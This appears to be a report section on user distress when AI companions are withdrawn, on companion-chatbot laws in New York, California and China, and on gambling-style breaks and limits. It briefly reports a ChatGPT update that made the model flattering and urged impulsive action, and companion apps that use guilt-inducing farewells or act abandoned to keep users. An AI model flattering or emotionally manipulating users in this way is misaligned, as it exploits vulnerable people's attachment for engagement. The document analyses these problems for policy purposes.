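On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, according to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). At the launch event, OpenAI had the old model write its own eulogy. Users protested, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

Users got GPT-4o back, but their access was not quite the same as before. In late September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might switch to another model when a conversation turned sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. Some people probably valued GPT-4o most in those conversations.

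On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models offered more warmth and more ways to adjust their tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. But Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) notes that only paying subscribers could choose between models. If OpenAI's figure covers all users, it understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who had a choice.

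| Date | What OpenAI withdrew | Time in use | Notice | What users got back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 April 2025 | The flattering update | About 4 days | None | The previous version, for everyone |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-4o | 451 days as default | Little or none | GPT-4o within days, for paying subscribers |
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o | 641 days since launch | 15 days | Nothing in ChatGPT |

No comparable campaign seems to have formed to save the April update. Four days may have been too short for most people to become attached to it. The April rollback also returned people to an assistant they already knew, whereas the August change replaced a familiar assistant with a new one.

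### What people said they had lost

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #Keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read and coded all of them. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. One user, who had named their companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," and another wished for a chance to say goodbye.

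Some users were angry about having no say. Among posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also made demands about rights or choice, compared with about 15% of other posts. Posts with those words were no more likely to express grief. This suggests a company could reduce some of the anger by changing how it withdraws a model, although only 31 posts used such words.

Wu followed the hashtag until the end of March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Posting peaked around GPT-4o's final retirement, so six months of extra access had not led the campaigners to accept losing it. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship and 28% cited the lack of an equivalent replacement. Wu sorted the posts with a language model and has not finished checking that model's accuracy.

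Both studies cover people who chose to post under a campaign's hashtag. They show that some users felt the withdrawal as a loss, but they can't show how many users did, how badly it affected them or how long it lasted.

### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

An earlier case, involving the companion app Replika, allows a comparison between posts before and after a change. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic role-play for users everywhere, without warning. Companions that had previously joined in now replied, "let's change the subject". Seven weeks later, the company let people who had signed up before February return to the old version.

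*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,072 posts from Replika forums on Reddit before the change with 9,721 posts from the weeks after it. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. The share of negative posts had barely changed over the same weeks of 2022. Expressions linked to mental health problems, such as "I want to die", appeared in 4 of the earlier posts (0.13%) and 63 of the later ones (0.65%). Forum moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

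This is better evidence of harm than the GPT-4o posts because it has a baseline. But it counts posts, not people, and unhappy customers have more reason to post. The data also stop at the end of February, so they cannot show whether people recovered after the company restored the feature.

De Freitas and colleagues tested restoration in a separate experiment. They asked 320 users of AI companions to imagine an update to their own companion. Those who imagined that it had turned cold scored 51 out of 100 for mourning, or 39 if the company also let them go back to the old version. Those who imagined no change in the companion scored 8 without that option and 16 with it, perhaps because the offer made them suspect a hidden change. An option to revert seems to reduce the harm without removing it, at least when people are only imagining the loss.

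Even improvements can feel like a loss. In another experiment with 302 users, mourning averaged 14 when the companion didn't change, 21 when it became better at understanding language, and 40 when its new abilities included being in love with more than 600 other users at the same time.

### Harm from the reversal, or dependence found too late?

If withdrawing a system can hurt people this much, a rule that forces companies to reverse changes will sometimes hurt the people it is meant to protect. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, a paper on mental health apps, suggests that distress after a sudden withdrawal may be an expected response and a matter for consumer protection.

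The same distress could also be a sign that the company let people become too dependent on the model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model optimized for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its removal, which makes their attachment itself a safety concern. OpenAI seems to have partly shared this worry, since it listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o.

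The strength of people's distress doesn't show whether the attachment was good for them, because people grieve for bad relationships as well as good ones. "Dependence" is also too strong a word for many of the protesters. Someone who had built a creative business around GPT-4o had an ordinary customer's complaint. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, says the evidence does not establish a clinical disorder even for companion apps. A more informative study would follow former users for several months to see whether they felt better and spent more time with other people, but none of these studies did that.

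Both readings may well be right. De Freitas and Cohen (2025) list "ambiguous loss" and "dysfunctional dependence" as risks of the same products in *Unregulated emotional risks of AI wellness apps*, and a reversal probably hurts most when people depend on what it removes. On either reading, a company has good reason to look for attachment before it becomes strong, and OpenAI did not routinely do so before the April update.

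OpenAI could easily have asked users how much they would miss GPT-4o. De Freitas and colleagues had 120 Replika users imagine losing various things and rate how much they would mourn each one. Replika averaged 64 out of 100, above a favourite car, app or brand but below a pet (75). These were keen users recruited through Replika's official channels, but a company that put the same question to a random sample of its users every few months would have some warning of how much a withdrawal would hurt them.

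Even a well-timed withdrawal may not restore people's earlier values, just as switching off X's algorithm did not shift users' opinions back.

### How to take something away

OpenAI gave GPT-4o's users 15 days' notice of its retirement, compared with about three months for its GPT-5 models. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep GPT-4o inside their custom chatbots until 3 April. This gave organizations that had to move their work seven weeks longer than people who used GPT-4o as a companion.

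Notice gives people time to act. *After the lights go out*, a study of posts on the Chinese platform Weibo about an AI agent's shutdown, describes the period after an announcement as a chance to save information, plan a move to another service or discuss substitutes. But notice doesn't prevent distress. Posting about GPT-4o rose rapidly once OpenAI announced the date, and in the four-week companion trial, distress rose mainly as the end approached.

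Lai proposes archives, optional access to old models, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one. OpenAI kept people's old conversations, but newer models now answer in them. It also continued to offer GPT-4o to software developers, but on 17 February it removed the developer version that was updated along with ChatGPT's. The most recent fixed copy it still offers dates from November 2024. So the later GPT-4o that many people had grown used to is no longer available to them, though OpenAI could have offered a fixed copy of it.

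Continued access has a drawback if nobody knows how long it will last. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) examined posts from five Reddit communities about AI companions. People who thought a change might be reversible tended to get stuck trying to fix their companion, while those who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure. GPT-4o's return in August may have encouraged the same hope, since it showed that protest could work. This can be consistent with the experiment in which an option to revert reduced mourning, because having a working option is different from hoping the company will relent. The safest arrangement is probably real access to the old version with a published end date.

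A company could instead withdraw a companion gradually, making it slightly less warm each week. Doing this without telling users would change their lives through small steps that nobody had agreed to, which is the problem the rule is supposed to solve. Telling them might not be enough, since about a fifth of the posts in Wu's study that made a demand objected to OpenAI's interference with how the model behaved. Letting users set the pace might work better, given what Poonsiriwong and colleagues found about endings people choose for themselves. Their prototypes include a cloud-shaped companion with a limited lifespan, which users would know about before they became attached. It is a design proposal and hasn't been tested as a remedy.

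Slow withdrawal also prolongs any harm the system is doing. A company should immediately withdraw a version that urges people to act on impulse, as OpenAI did with the April update, particularly when few people have had time to get used to it. Slower effects are harder to handle because many users may be attached by the time a company can detect them. One compromise is to release a major change to a small share of users for several months and measure their reliance on it before releasing it to everyone else. A reversal would still hurt people in that group, but far fewer than after a full release.

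## Reminders every two or three hours: companion laws in New York, California and China

OpenAI decided for itself how much notice to give GPT-4o's users and whether to check how attached they were. Governments have begun to set rules for AI companions. New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025, California's on 1 January 2026 and China's on 15 July 2026. Each requires companies to interrupt some long conversations with a reminder, and China's also requires them to respond when a user becomes too dependent.

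### What each law requires

In New York, a company that offers an AI companion must tell users, aloud or in writing, that they are not communicating with a human. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires this notice at the start of an interaction, but not more than once a day. If the interaction continues, the company must repeat the notice at least every three hours. The rule covers adults as well as children. The Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) also requires the companion to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services.

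New York's definition of a companion is fairly narrow. Under the State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), the system must remember earlier interactions, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The law exempts customer service bots, internal business tools and anything "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. If Hanna lived in New York, the law would probably cover her companion but might not cover the assistant she asks about her brother.

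The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) gives adults less. Companies must tell them that a chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. The reminder every three hours is for users the company knows to be minors, and the company must provide it "by default", which seems to allow for switching it off. The law exempts bots that people use "only" for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so a general assistant that people also confide in is more likely to fall under California's law than New York's.

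China's Interim Measures cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide ongoing emotional interaction. They exempt customer service, work assistants, education and similar services that don't involve such interaction. A full translation by a Japanese law firm, シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), shows that the two-hour reminder applies to every user. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists it among the duties towards users who show signs of dependence, but the relevant article of the Measures treats the two separately. An earlier draft required a reminder to take a break, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* The final version requires only a reminder to pay attention to how long they have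 been using the service.

| | New York | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the timed reminder | All users | Users the company knows are minors | All users |
| Timing | Every three hours of a continuing interaction | Every three hours of a continuing interaction | Every two hours of continuous use |
| Message | You are not communicating with a human | Take a break; the chatbot is not human | Mind the time |
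| Main penalty | Up to $15,000 a day | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) and an order to stop the service |

China's largest fine equals two days of New York's maximum daily penalty, so the order to stop the service is probably the bigger threat. In New York, only the attorney general can seek the penalty. California lets users sue, but they must show that a violation injured them. Someone harmed gradually over a year of conversations would struggle to prove that a few missing reminders had caused the harm.

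Newer American laws mostly address other dangers. Washington and Oregon have passed companion laws, effective 1 January 2027. According to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, these laws focus on suicide, self-harm and sexual exploitation, and protect minors from tactics such as messages in which a chatbot acts abandoned. No American statute has a general ban on making adults dependent on chatbots. Maine requires companies to disclose that a chatbot is not human but sets no interval for repeating the disclosure, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. The GUARD Act, a federal bill introduced in October 2025, would require disclosure and ban AI companions for minors.

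Enforcement has been slow too. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they assess the safety of companion chatbots. Nearly a year later, Just Security reported that the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

### 304 hours without a timed reminder

Suppose Hanna talks to her companion for 50 minutes every evening for a year. That adds up to about 304 hours, or 38 eight-hour days, but she would never get a timed reminder under any of the three laws. Someone who used a companion only once, for a little over three hours, would get one in New York.

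In New York, Hanna would see the opening notice up to 365 times a year. But it would be the same in December as in January, and it would not show how much time she had spent or what had changed. In California, she might see no notice at all, because she is an adult who knows she is talking to an AI.

The timed reminders appear after a conversation has lasted a fixed number of hours, with no baseline for measuring how the user has changed. They also don't impose a delay, since she can dismiss the message and carry on. As with the two sales rules, the default is to continue if she does nothing.

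Some evidence suggests that long sessions matter. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* reports a survey of 404 people that linked longer typical sessions to loneliness through problematic chatbot use, but it questioned them only once, so loneliness may have led to the long sessions. And people in the four-week companion trial became more distressed at parting even though they talked for at most 200 minutes over the month, roughly the length of one session that would trigger a reminder.

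Companies' voluntary measures have similar gaps. In August 2025, OpenAI began showing ChatGPT users reminders to take a break during long sessions, but a 50-minute session like Hanna's might not count as long. Character.AI capped use by under-18s at two hours a day, according to Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026). That cap would limit a teenager who talks for 50 minutes three times in one day, who would get none of the three laws' timed reminders if each conversation counted as a separate session. The cap would not affect someone who talks for 50 minutes once a day.

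### Who decides when a session ends

The law firm Davis Polk points out that New York's law doesn't specify how to tell when one interaction ends and the next begins. California's law and China's Measures don't define a continuing interaction or continuous use either. People often leave a conversation with a companion to do something else, such as cook dinner, and then come back. Companies therefore have to choose how long a break must last to end a session, and that choice can determine whether anyone sees a reminder.

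Suppose Hanna chats for 70 minutes, hangs out the washing for 20, chats for another 70, makes lunch for 20 and chats for a final 70. She has chatted for three and a half hours in total. The table shows how many timed reminders she would get under three ways of counting.

| How the company counts | Three-hour rule | Two-hour rule |
|---|---|---|
| A silence of 15 minutes ends the session | 0 | 0 |
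| A silence of 30 minutes ends it; only talking time counts | 1 | 1 |
| A silence of 30 minutes ends it; the gaps count too | 1 | 2 |

A company that chose the 15-minute limit could reasonably say that Hanna had already taken two breaks. That is a good answer if the rule is meant to stop people from losing track of an afternoon, but a poor one if it is meant to protect them from gradual change, because hanging out the washing doesn't undo any change from the previous 70 minutes. Each new session resets the count to zero, which has the same effect as resetting a baseline.

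Lawmakers could avoid the problem by counting total use instead. If a reminder appeared after every 20 hours of use, the user who spends 50 minutes a night would see the first on her 24th evening and about 15 a year. Companies could easily calculate the total, since their logs already record when people use the service, and China's safety assessments cover usage time. The reminders would still not show whether her values had changed. The best evidence on whether such interruptions change behaviour comes from gambling.

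### How a company might notice dependence

China's dependence provisions come closer to Hanna's problem. When a company finds that a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, it must display a prominent warning, such as a pop-up. The Measures also forbid companies from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact or induce dependence.

Another provision bans excessive flattery that makes users dependent and damages their real relationships. The Japanese translation reads as though the damage to relationships is part of a single offence, whereas the English summary in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) joins the parts with "or". If it is a single offence, a regulator would have to show both that Hanna had become dependent and that her friendships had suffered.

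*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Lonely people tended to seek companionship from chatbots, and doing so may have made them lonelier over time. It makes sense to look for patterns over months, because no single conversation would reveal such a change.

But the Measures do not define dependence or give a threshold for it. A company could track how often a user returns, how late at night she talks and whether her use has grown since her first week. In the example, Hanna talks for 50 minutes every evening from the start, so there would be no growth to flag.

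Usage figures also don't cover the rest of a person's life. Two users could have identical logs even if one spent the rest of the evening with her family and the other spoke to nobody. *Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction* draws on power-dependence theory, in which a person depends more on a source of companionship when she has fewer alternatives. By this definition, Hanna becomes more dependent as she sees less of her friends, even if her time on the app stays the same.

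To tell the two users apart, a company would have to ask them or analyse what they say. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that even detecting suicidal thoughts may lead companies to keep chat logs and draw sensitive conclusions about users' mental health. Detecting dependence could require more monitoring, because a person can express suicidal thoughts in one message, while dependence shows only when someone links months of conversations. Privacy rules prevented such linking in the study of Claude's users.

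The Measures require companies to protect privacy while looking for risks, and let users copy and delete their conversation history. If Hanna saved a copy, she would have a record of how she talked about her friends in January, which is the closest thing to a baseline in any of the three laws. If she deleted the history, the company might lose the evidence of her dependence. She should be free to delete it, but a rule that relies on old conversations could fail for the users who most want privacy.

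A company also has some reason not to look hard for signs of dependence, because its duty to warn a user begins only when it finds them. The Measures partly address this by requiring companies to be able to warn of excessive dependence. They also require a safety assessment when a service launches, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. But that assessment has no separate category for dependence, according to Just Security, so a company could submit detailed usage figures without estimating how many users were dependent.

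董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, want clearer definitions and would consider users' mental condition when deciding who needs special protection. This would identify the people who need help more accurately than age does, but companies would need still more sensitive information. Regularly asking users how much they would miss the companion would be less intrusive.

### The largest apps removed their personas

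Some companies avoided the problem by withdrawing the feature. On the day the Measures took effect, China's two largest AI apps, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, closed the services that let users create their own AI personas. Users had ten days' notice, five fewer than OpenAI gave before it finally retired GPT-4o. Tencent's Yuanbao had done the same on 30 June.

Just Security describes users mourning personas they had modelled on dead relatives, and others losing a companion they had talked to daily for two years. Some parents were relieved. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app, and many smaller apps kept operating as before.

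The Measures ban virtual partners and relatives for minors but not for adults, so the companies went further than the text required. They may have found it easier to remove a feature than to work out what "ongoing emotional interaction" covers. The removal was an abrupt loss for the people the dependence provisions are supposed to protect. The Measures require companies to give advance notice, where they can, before stopping a service, but set no minimum notice period.

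The rule on leaving is more clearly helpful. When a user asks to stop, the company must end the session promptly and may not prolong the conversation. That would rule out the guilt-inducing farewells that some companion apps use. But the rule helps only people who want to leave, and by December Hanna doesn't want to.

### Do reminders that a chatbot isn't human help?

When a Chinese company finds that a user is dependent, it must warn her that the content comes from an AI. This rule assumes that people become less attached when they remember what they are talking to. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a commentary by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) write that users who clearly know they are talking to a machine are much less likely to become dependent, but they offer no evidence for this.

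Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo (2026) dispute it in an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. They point to several studies in which people with strong attachments to chatbots already knew that the chatbots weren't human. They also worry that reminders could strengthen attachment, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip, and confiding makes them feel closer to it.

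Reminders may also harm users. Some users feel supported by a companion but sad that it isn't a person, and Laestadius thinks a reminder could make an isolated user feel more alone. In the most extreme case, a user might think of suicide as a way of joining the chatbot. Campos-Castillo says one young person who died by suicide had expressed this wish in a final message.

The strongest part of the objection is the evidence that users already know a chatbot isn't human. The claim that reminders deepen attachment is weaker, since people may confide in a chatbot because it isn't human without confiding more each time a notice reminds them. The two researchers cite no trial comparing users who got reminders with users who didn't. They present the harm as a possibility and ask for research on wording and timing. Their argument is a reason to test reminders before relying on them, but it doesn't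 prove that the laws do damage.

New York's enacted section requires the notice to state only that the user is not communicating with a human, although Campos-Castillo says in *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026) that it must state that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". Users are more likely to know the first of these already. In the four-week trial, warm chatbots made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious, and a person can believe this while knowing that she isn't talking to a human. A notice about feelings would address the belief more directly, but it might also be more painful to read.

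The objection mostly doesn't apply to China's two-hour reminder, because that reminder concerns only the time. It applies much more to the pop-up for dependent users, which goes to the people most likely to be hurt and tells them something they probably know. A message about the pattern of use, such as how many evenings someone had spent with the companion that month, might tell the user something new.

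Laestadius wants researchers to find out when companies should withhold a reminder, for instance while a user is talking about being lonely. Companies in New York and California already have to detect suicidal expressions, so they could delay a notice at such moments without much extra monitoring, if the law let them. But New York's law requires the notice at least every three hours, whatever the user is talking about.

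## Gambling: forced pauses, and limits that are slow to raise and quick to lower

Gambling regulators required interruptions long before anyone wrote a law on AI companions, and researchers have tested some of them on thousands of real players. Gambling is a fair comparison because its losses also build up through steps that hardly matter one by one. Germany's 16 states regulate online gambling through a joint treaty, the *Glücksspielstaatsvertrag 2021* (2020). Its section on online slot games, *GlüStV 2021*, limits the stake to one euro a game and requires games to last at least five seconds on average. A player can start about 720 games in an hour, so she could lose hundreds of euros in an evening without betting more than one euro at a time.

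The treaty also requires the player to start every game herself after the previous one has ended. This gives her more decisions than Hanna gets from an app that plays the next video automatically. But 720 decisions an hour don't make anyone stop and think, so regulators have added forced pauses.

### Notices and compulsory breaks

In Britain, the on-screen notice is called a reality check. *RTS 13*, part of the Gambling Commission's technical standards for online gambling, requires operators to let players choose how often a message shows them the time since their session began. Players must acknowledge the message to remove it, and under the Commission's guidance they generally can't bet on a new game until they do. Under the same guidance, the message should also offer a way to leave and a link to their account history.

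Germany sets the interval at 60 minutes. Each time it passes, a player can continue only after expressly confirming that she has seen a notice of the time. For slot games, she must then wait five minutes.

The German treaty also specifies when a session ends, which the companion laws do not. The operator must sign a player off after 30 minutes without input. If the rule applied to companions, Hanna's afternoon of three 70-minute chats with two 20-minute gaps would count as one session, and she would have to confirm four notices. Her usual 50 minutes in the evening would still produce no notices.

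Norway requires a longer break, of at least 15 minutes after an hour of play on KongKasino, the online casino of the state operator Norsk Tipping. Lotteritilsynet's *Vedtak med pålegg om retting og tvangsmulkt* (2026), an order from the Norwegian gambling regulator, describes a customer who played for nearly two hours without one. The customer reached the one-hour mark during a 43-minute bonus round. The system did not register bets in that round as play, so it treated the customer as having already taken a break.

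Norsk Tipping argued that the regulation did not define "an hour's play". Lotteritilsynet replied that the phrase's ordinary meaning was enough, and that someone actively playing a bonus round is not having a break. It gave the company until 15 November 2026 to fix the problem, with a penalty of 15,000 kroner for each day after that. An AI companion company that counted only typed messages could make the same mistake, for instance when a user listened to her chatbot read a story for 20 minutes.

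### A waiting period for a setting

A deposit limit is the most a player can pay into her account in a given period. Under the Gambling Commission's *RTS 12*, British operators must prompt customers to set one when they register or first pay in, and customers who don't want a limit must actively decline it. The limit must cover gross deposits, so withdrawing money doesn't make room for paying in more. Operators had until the end of September 2026 to offer such limits, according to Focus Gaming News' *British gambling operators granted more time to prepare*.

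Suppose a player has used up her limit of £50 a week by Friday night and asks to raise it to £200. The operator must wait at least 24 hours, and she must then confirm the request. If she changes her mind or forgets, the limit stays at £50. If she instead asks to lower it to £20, the operator must do so immediately unless a technical failure prevents it.

This is a cooling-off period for a standing setting. The limit covers every bet, so nobody has to work out which of several hundred was the important one. A request to raise the limit triggers the cooling-off period, and the baseline is the player's earlier limit, which the operator has on record. The increase lapses if the player does nothing, whereas a contract under the two sales rules stands if the buyer does nothing.

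Germany and Norway also make limits slower to raise than to lower, with different waiting times. The Norwegian entries come from a 2022 English-language draft of the *Regulations relating to gambling games*.

| | Lowering a limit | Raising a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | At once | After at least 24 hours, if the player confirms |
| Germany | At once | After seven days |
| Norway (2022 draft) | At once | After at least 24 hours for daily limits; from the first of the next month for monthly ones |

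The Norwegian draft applies this to time as well as money. Players of casino-type games must set a daily time limit, which they can shorten at once but lengthen only after a day's wait. A daily allowance for an AI companion would look similar.

A waiting period does not stop a limit from creeping upwards. If a player starts with a limit of 50 and raises it by 10% each time, the 32nd increase takes it past 1,000. She could get there in about a month with a 24-hour wait before each increase, or in about seven months with a seven-day wait. Each increase is small relative to the previous limit, so a delay alone has the same weakness as a step rule. Germany also caps a player's total monthly deposits across all operators, normally at €1,000, and tracks them in a central file. *RTS 12* sets no such cap, though it requires operators to prompt active customers at least every six months to review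 their accounts.

Germany also lets a player stop immediately. Wherever she can play, the operator must display a button that locks her out of online casino games, slots, poker and sports betting for 24 hours. The operator may not ask her to confirm after she presses it.

### What a message does on its own

The evidence for simple messages is weak. *Is "Pop-Up" Messaging in Online Slot Machine Gambling Effective as a Responsible Gambling Strategy?* (Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths, 2014) studied a message that appeared after 1,000 consecutive slot games. It compared 400,000 sessions from before the operator introduced the message with 400,000 from afterwards. With the message, nine times as many players stopped at 1,000 games, but they were still a small minority.

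Auer and Griffiths (2015) then compared two versions of the message in *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up in a real-world setting*, using 1.6 million sessions. The plain version stopped 0.67% of the players who saw it. A version that added a comparison with other people's play and a prompt to think about their own stopped 1.39%. The additions roughly doubled the effect, but about 986 of every 1,000 players who saw them carried on. People who have just played 1,000 games in a row are probably harder to interrupt than most, and an earlier message might work better.

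These results suggest that the timed reminders in the companion laws may not work well, though the results for the fuller message give some support to telling people about their own pattern of use.

### Short breaks and long ones

Norsk Tipping used to stop its online players for 90 seconds after an hour of continuous play. *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2021) tested longer breaks with 21,129 of these players. For five weeks in spring 2020, the researchers randomly assigned players to breaks of 90 seconds, five minutes or 15 minutes. Some players also saw how much they had bet, won and lost that day. The control group, about 60% of players, kept the old 90-second break.

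The researchers measured how long players stayed away after the compulsory break ended. Players stopped for 15 minutes voluntarily stayed away disproportionately longer than those stopped for 90 seconds or five minutes. The length of the compulsory break made no difference to how much players bet when they returned. Information about wins and losses had no additional effect on either measure. That last result fits poorly with the doubling that Auer and Griffiths found, but their message compared players with other people, while the Norwegian message reported only the player's own totals.

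Two of the groups had the same 90-second break, but one also got a logout button. Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2023) say in a follow-up, *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling*, that the first results suggested players benefited from this button. They also found that people clicked it more often during longer breaks. Long breaks seem to help partly by giving people time to decide to leave.

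The follow-up tracked players until the end of July, more than two months after everyone had gone back to 90-second breaks. Only a fraction of the effect remained, mainly among people who had received many of the 15-minute breaks. The breaks therefore changed behaviour mostly while they were in force, with little sign that players learned to pause by themselves. The longer breaks did not seem to drive players away, which companies often worry about. Losing players could also have weakened protection, since people who leave a regulated site may move to one without breaks.

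### Do people make up for the break afterwards?

A forced break might only postpone gambling, or even increase it. The main evidence for a rebound comes from an earlier study by Auer and colleagues of 7,190 people who played on Norwegian gaming terminals, which stopped them for 90 seconds after an hour. *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*, a later paper on British casino players, reports that the Norwegian break had no significant effect on stakes or playing time in the next session, but that players spent more over the following 24 hours. Hopfgartner and colleagues describe the same study as finding higher stakes and longer sessions straight after the break, which makes the rebound sound stronger.

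Every terminal stopped players after an hour, so the study had no comparison group that had played as long without a break. It instead compared these players with people who had bet and won similar amounts but had stopped slightly before the hour. People who reach the hour are likely to be keener gamblers, which could explain their extra spending even if the break caused no rebound.

The randomized trial avoids that problem. It shows that a 15-minute break caused no more of a rebound than a 90-second one, at least in the first hour after players returned. But even the control group had a 90-second break, so the trial cannot rule out a rebound or show whether a 90-second break is better or worse than none.

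Another reason for caution is that a short break may increase craving. In a laboratory study by Alex Blaszczynski and colleagues, 141 university students played simulated blackjack for 15 minutes and then had a break of eight minutes, three minutes or none. The longer the break, the more they craved gambling. But they were not playing for real money and had little time to become absorbed, so the result is hard to apply to habitual gamblers. A similar effect is at least plausible for AI companions, since people in the four-week trial became more distressed at parting as the end of their access approached. A short break could remind someone how much she wants to return without lasting long enough for the feeling to pass.

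The largest reported effects come from a longer break with a different trigger. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, a review of the evidence, describes an operator that imposed a 60-minute break on anyone who made ten deposits within 24 hours. Among 2,021 British customers, the share who stopped depositing rose from 27% to 68% on the day of a break, and the share who stopped gambling rose from 0.1% to 45%. Some of those people had probably run out of money or were about to stop anyway, so the break probably doesn't explain all of the increase. But the trigger is sensible because it counts repeated acts over a day, and a short pause does not reset it.

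### A pause before opening an app

The app one sec applies the same idea to social media. Users choose which apps they want to open less often. When a user taps one of those apps, one sec makes her wait a few seconds, shows her a message about her recent attempts to open it, and lets her choose whether to continue.

Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023) studied 280 users for six weeks in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (PNAS). In 36% of attempts to open an app, people closed it after the pause. By the sixth week, they were also trying to open these apps 37% less often than in the first. The researchers estimate that these changes together reduced actual openings by 57%. If users had been getting used to the pause and tapping through it automatically, one would expect the opposite trend.

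That is far more than the gambling messages achieved, but people who install such an app already want to use social media less, so their attempts to open it might have fallen somewhat even without the app. Riedel also developed one sec, so independent replications would be welcome.

The field study could not show which part of the interruption worked, so the researchers ran an online experiment in which 500 people could watch viral social media clips. They tested the delay, the message and the option to turn back separately. The option to turn back had the strongest effect. The delay also reduced how many clips people watched, but the message had no measurable effect. This agrees with the Norwegian trial, in which a log-out button seemed to help and a summary of losses did not.

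So a law meant to get people to stop using AI companions sometimes would work better if it required the app to ask "Do you want to continue?" instead of telling them they are talking to a machine. The question should require an answer, and leaving should be as easy as staying. A delay of a few seconds would probably also help. How well this works after a year is unknown, because the one sec study lasted six weeks and the Norwegian experiment five.

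### Settings for a companion

A company could apply the British deposit rule to several companion settings, and a daily time allowance is the easiest. If Hanna had set 30 minutes in January and wanted 50 in March, she would ask for the change, wait a week and confirm it. She could cut the allowance to 15 minutes whenever she liked. The rule would need a low starting point, because someone who begins with unlimited time never has to ask for more. Britain's rule has the same gap, since a player can start with any limit she likes.

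Warmth is also adjustable, but in the four-week trial attachment peaked at +0.5, below the warmest setting of +1. A user who lowered the warmth from +1 to +0.5 might therefore become more attached. Gambling with less money is reliably safer, but for warmth a regulator would first have to establish which direction reduces the risk, and that might differ between users.

Memory made little difference in that trial, so a delay before switching it on might not achieve much. A player loses nothing by lowering her deposit limit, but a user who deletes a companion's memory may lose it for good. It would be safer for the company to stop using the memory at once but keep it for a few months in case the user regrets the decision.

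Under the British rule, a customer's limit may "only be increased at the customer's request". This condition would be especially useful for AI systems because it binds the operator as well as the player. Under an equivalent rule, a company could not release an update that made a companion warmer, as OpenAI's April 2025 update made ChatGPT more flattering, unless each user asked for the change and later confirmed it.

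This scheme is harder to apply to AI advisers and feeds. It isn't clear what the lower setting would be for advice about Hanna's brother, since an assistant that sided with her less might side with him more.

### Money has a meter

A deposit limit works because it restricts money, which is what the player stands to lose. If she can pay in only £50 a week, she cannot lose more than £50 a week of new money, even if her attitude to gambling changes. Minutes and warmth measure only a person's exposure to an AI companion. Nobody knows how much exposure it takes to move a person's values by 0.1 SD, and two people with the same allowance could change by very different amounts.

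The rule also applies only when somebody asks for a higher limit. If Hanna set a limit of 50 minutes a day in January and kept to it, she would never trigger a waiting period, and her values could drift all year.

Even when a waiting period begins, it mainly protects people from impulses. A gambler who wants to win back her losses on Friday night may well see things differently on Saturday. But if Hanna asked for more time with her companion in December, she would probably want it just as much a week later.

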